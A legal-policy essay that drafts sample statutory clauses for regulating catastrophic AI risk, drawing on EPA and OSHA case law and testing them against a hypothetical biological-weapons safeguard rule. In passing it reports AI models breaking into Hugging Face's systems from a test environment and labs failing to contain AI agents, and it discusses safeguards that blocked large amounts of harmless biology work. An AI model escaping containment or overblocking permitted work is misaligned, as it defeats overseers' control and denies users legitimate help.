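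> *Illustration (doubtful evidence):* Where reputable evidence supports more than one estimate of a danger, the Secretary may rely on the more protective estimate, and shall explain that choice.

In Maine Lobstermen, the fisheries agency lost because the authority it cited for making pessimistic assumptions was in a committee report rather than in the Act. This clause puts that authority in the statute itself. The conditions about reputable evidence and explanation add little to the Secretary's burden, because courts reviewing OSHA's rules already required both.

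> *Illustration (trivial risks):* The Secretary shall exempt a model if published tests show that it gives a person seeking to cause a catastrophic harm no material help beyond what that person could get without it. The Secretary may make no other exemption for small risks.

After the dye and pesticide cases, an agency can't count on a court to add an exception for tiny risks to an absolute rule. For pesticides, regulators could use a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, estimated from animal studies, as the cutoff. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so the exemption depends on how much help the model gives. The law covers only "material" help because a law that covered any measurable help would become stricter each time researchers improved their tests, as nearly happened with plastic bottles in *Monsanto*.

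### How strict the safeguards must be

A margin-of-safety clause could read: "The safeguards shall be sufficient, but not more than necessary, to protect the public from catastrophic harm with an adequate margin of safety. The margin shall protect against abilities of the model, and ways around its safeguards, that testing has not yet identified, and against dangers whose importance experts dispute."

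Justice Scalia defined "requisite" as "sufficient, but not more than necessary" in *Whitman*, where the Court held that the Clean Air Act gave EPA enough guidance. The second sentence adapts the D.C. Circuit's description of the margin of safety in *Lead Industries*. Tying the margin to a defined harm also limits it. For example, the Secretary could not use it to regulate offensive or biased output, and a company would find it harder to argue that Congress had given the Secretary control of the whole industry.

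> *Illustration (permitted factors):* In deciding whether to require safeguards, when to revise them and how much protection they must give, the Secretary shall consider only the probability and severity of catastrophic harms, the quality of the evidence, and any danger to life that the safeguards would create. The Secretary shall not consider cost in making these decisions. In choosing among safeguards that give the required protection, the Secretary shall consider cost and the loss of beneficial uses, but need not analyse every alternative.

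This clause separates safety from cost, as Judge Bork did for vinyl chloride and Congress did for chemicals in 2016. It mentions revision because the Kentucky Attorney General is asking the Supreme Court to review the ban on considering cost when EPA revises an air standard early. The last few words are there because EPA lost the asbestos case partly for not working out the costs and benefits of milder measures.

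The reference to dangers created by the safeguards also has a precedent. Before EPA could prohibit a fuel additive under the 1970 Act, it had to publish a finding that the likely replacement would be less dangerous to health. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Ethyl* that this was the only conclusion the Act expressly required EPA to "find" before regulating a fuel for health reasons. With AI, the replacement might be a less protected model that anyone can download.

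### Making the Secretary decide

> *Illustration (duty and deadline):* Within 90 days of receiving a qualifying test result, incident report or petition, the Secretary shall decide whether the model may reasonably be anticipated to contribute to a catastrophic harm, and shall publish the reasons. The Secretary may not decline to decide because of uncertainty. Until the Secretary decides, the developer shall not weaken its existing safeguards. The Secretary shall review each decision every year, and may revise it sooner without a full review.

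Statutes often make a duty depend on an official's finding without requiring the official to make one. A sample clause from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) has this problem. Under the clause, a hypothetical law on exporting risky models would take effect only after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the law covered. The system would have to make each type of error no more than 1% of the time and cost at most $10,000 per check. LawAI acknowledged that nothing in the text would force the Secretary to make the determination, so a deregulatory administration could delay the law well beyond what legislators intended.

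Under *Massachusetts v. EPA*, an agency can cite profound uncertainty as a reason not to make a judgment, and it has no deadline for making one. The clause closes both gaps. Ninety days is a guess at a workable period. EPA's handling of chlorpyrifos suffered first from years of delay and then from a rushed deadline. The sentence about early revision would prevent another dispute like the one in *Kentucky v. EPA*.

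> *Illustration (power to halt):* If the Secretary reasonably concludes that no other safeguard would give the required protection, the Secretary may prohibit or suspend the training, internal use, release or sale of the model.

After West Virginia v. EPA, a court would probably refuse to find a power this large in a general word like "safeguards". The 1970 fuel provision is a good model because it let EPA "control or prohibit the manufacture, introduction into commerce, offering for sale, or sale" of an additive. An AI statute should also name training and internal use, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so from a test environment. The condition that nothing milder would work makes the power easier to defend, but companies would cite the asbestos case and demand proof that every milder measure had failed. The clause therefore requires only a reasonable conclusion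 that milder measures would not work.

### A rule on biological weapons

Suppose the Secretary uses these powers to require developers to maintain safeguards against their models helping people make biological weapons. The evidence available in late 2026 is mixed.

The best experiment is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks related to working with viruses. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

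But the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people finished, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warned against using the results to estimate the worst case, partly because newer models and tools were already appearing.

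Thirteen months after the trial ended, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the company was treating the model as able to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the lower of its two thresholds. Anthropic did not think the model had reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds of weapons, because weaknesses limited its ability to replace scarce human experts. The company released the model with expanded biological safeguards. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that a newer model was also below the higher threshold, but doubted that tests for that threshold would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

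These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the trial measured what beginners achieved with models from 2025, while Anthropic was assessing a much later model. Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported the company's statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. This is a company's account of its own users, but it suggests that some of the people worth worrying about already have training.

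### The same rule under three wordings

If the statute required the Secretary to show that a model "will cause" mass deaths, the rule would almost certainly fail. The only large trial found no significant effect on completion, and a person would still have to choose to carry out an attack. EPA won under the words "will endanger" in *Ethyl* only because the D.C. Circuit read "endanger" to mean less than actual harm. "Cause" can't be read that way, so the Secretary could probably win only after an attack.

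If a statute used the phrase "unreasonable risk", the result would depend on whether cost counted and which court heard the case. Safeguards can be a burden when they block harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because they were stopping too much of it. Anthropic still barred some work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, including virology and toxicology. A company could cite the change as proof that a milder rule was available.

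A rough calculation with invented figures shows how exposed the Secretary would be in court. Suppose that without AI, an attack that kills 100,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, or 10 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that AI multiplies this risk by the same factor as it multiplied success in the trial, and that safeguards costing $200 million a year remove the whole increase.

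| Effect of AI in the trial | Extra expected deaths a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (low end of the range) | None | No lives saved |
| 1.42 (best estimate) | 4.2 | About $48 million |
| 2.62 (high end of the range) | 16.2 | About $12 million |

The Fifth Circuit refused to accept a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life saved for banning asbestos pipe, so a rule based on the middle row might be struck down. A judge who wanted numbers would also notice that success in a laboratory exercise is a poor guide to the chance of an attack. The Secretary would have a better chance if the statute excluded cost, as the chemicals law has since 2016 for deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. But in the solvent case the Fifth Circuit still rejected a cautious assumption for lack of evidence.

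The rule would probably survive review if the statute used the phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" and included a margin of safety. The Secretary could cite the participants' partial progress, the improvement in models since 2025, the company's own classification and the number of people an attack could kill. No single item is conclusive, but in *Ethyl* the court let EPA rely on many inconclusive studies together. The margin of safety would account for the chance that someone finds a new way around the safeguards.

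The Secretary could still lose in court by handling the evidence badly. Five Justices blocked EPA's ozone plan in 2024 over one unanswered objection, so the Secretary would have to discuss the trial and explain why it did not settle the question. Adopting Anthropic's classification without checking how the company reached it would also be risky. A rule that blocked nearly all questions about biology would probably be stricter than "necessary", given how much Anthropic was able to unblock.

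A court that upheld this rule might also uphold a Secretary's decision, based on the same evidence, not to issue one. The deadline clause would require the Secretary to decide and publish reasons, but more than one decision can be reasonable under the endangerment wording.

The statute should also specify what counts as a "model". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, with extra safeguards on the form for general use. If the Secretary judged the underlying model, the form without those safeguards could count against both. EPA lost the solvent case partly over a similar question, whether to judge a chemical as a whole or use by use.

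### Where the comparison with pollution breaks down

EPA could set a margin of safety for lead because doctors had linked different amounts of lead in the blood to different kinds of harm. It could pick a point on that scale and calculate backwards to a limit for lead in the air. Catastrophic harm from AI has no comparable dose to measure and, so far, no victims from whom to work out a scale, so an official who wanted a tenfold margin would have no baseline to apply it to.

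AI also differs from lead in ways that would matter even with better data. Lead stays the same for decades and does not change in response to a rule. But people who want to misuse a model will look for ways around its safeguards, and new models come out quickly. Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so the evidence behind a rule could be out of date before a court heard the case.

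Some of EPA's other work is closer to AI regulation than its work on lead. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) searched for federal agencies whose experience could guide AI regulation, and EPA scored highest overall. Experts interviewed for the study noted that many EPA rules, such as those on possible carcinogens, deal with very uncertain or infrequent risks. But even for benzene, EPA could extrapolate from workers who had developed leukaemia. The study's scores also came partly from counting words in regulations, and its attempt to measure how far agencies focus on unlikely disasters produced no valid results. The study is therefore better evidence that EPA's work resembles AI regulation in dealing with uncertainty than in dealing with catastrophic risks.

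One reply is to give more weight to severity. Noam Kolt argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should weigh the worst outcomes more heavily, because conventional methods encourage officials to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. *Ethyl* supports a similar approach. Giving severity more weight helps an agency decide whether to act, but not how wide a margin to set. If nobody can estimate the probability, it can also justify almost anything. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths. The judges in *Ethyl* saw this problem and noted that regulators may pay little attention to very remote disasters.

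A better reply is that the Secretary can measure something connected to the harm. For example, the Secretary could decide that skilled testers trying to get dangerous help from a model may succeed in at most 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A tenfold margin, like the one the D.C. Circuit accepted for the pesticide endrin, would lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that a model met it, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes. A court could check whether the Secretary had applied this scale consistently. Developers already think in terms of safety margins. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, while it worked on blocking fewer harmless requests.

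Nobody can measure how many successful attempts in testing correspond to one attack, whereas researchers could check a child's blood lead against the child's IQ. The trial shows how far such measures can mislead, since the AI models did well on written biology tests but barely helped beginners finish the work. Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its safety policy. The Secretary should therefore choose and publish the measure. Courts would probably accept a well-explained one, as they accepted EPA's tests on shrimp, but their approval would not show that the margin was wide enough.

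### The case against precaution

Critics have long argued that the precautionary principle, taken literally, leads to paralysis. Restricting a model that helps researchers develop vaccines could also lead to deaths, so a rule against every unproven danger would forbid both releasing the model and restricting it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes one version under which an activity must stop "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Read literally, that requires 100% certainty, a higher standard than for a criminal conviction. Hawaii's proof-of-safety bill had some of this problem. The sample clauses avoid most of it because the Secretary must make a finding before restricting anything and count any danger to life that the safeguards create.

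The complaint about lost benefits is harder to answer. Kaivanto describes a 2019 paper from the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which argued that speculative concerns should not hold back AI's concrete benefits. It drew on the writer Adam Thierer, who thinks society should usually allow new technologies and deal with problems later. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warned that precaution could distort regulators' priorities, protect established companies and stifle innovation. Anthropic's 85% cut shows that the concern is justified, since a safety-minded company had been blocking a great deal of harmless biology.

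Waiting for problems to appear works when the first ones are small and reversible, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people or a model that a developer has released for anyone to copy. AEI prefers rules for specific applications to general ones. That makes sense for a medical or lending tool, but a general-purpose chatbot that helps with a weapon has no separate "weapons application" to regulate.

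Some dangers are more speculative than others. The biology rule rests on a trial, company tests and reports of misuse, even if they disagree. A Secretary who wanted to halt a model because it might one day escape human control would have less direct evidence, and the clause on doubtful evidence would help only if reputable evidence supported the prediction.

Kaivanto proposes a middle course. A regulator should block a technology if the expected loss from wrongly blocking it is much smaller than the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, and allow it if the reverse is true. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, perhaps by allowing limited trials in a "regulatory sandbox". The size of this middle range depends on how well scientists can distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones. If they can't, the range disappears and the regulator has to risk whichever mistake seems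 to carry the smaller expected loss.

That fits the yearly reviews and early revisions in the sample clauses, but a sandbox is useful only if nothing escapes it. LawAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before late August 2026.

Clear text matters most to a judge who is sceptical of the agency but takes the statute seriously. Judge Tamm opposed EPA in *Ethyl* but later upheld its ban on PCBs, relying partly on the statute's "ample" margin of safety. His vote is evidence against another objection, that drafting hardly matters because judges decide these cases according to how much they trust the agency. The best evidence for that objection is *Ethyl* itself, where the panel and the full court reached opposite results under the same words. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), Judge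 Wright accused the panel's majority of substituting its own judgment for EPA's.

In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published by LawAI, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need to impose restrictions later. They assume a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, and think governments would need years to build this capacity. After the containment failures, their colleague Mackenzie Arnold called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate and a clearer view of how companies use models internally.

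These proposals would also help defend a precaution mandate in court, just as a risk estimate helped OSHA defend its second benzene rule. An agency that had collected incident reports and test results for several years could present them to a judge, while one that started after an alarming test would have to rely mostly on the developer's account. The risk is that, without a deadline for decisions, a government could build the capacity to gather this evidence and still never use the powers it holds in reserve.
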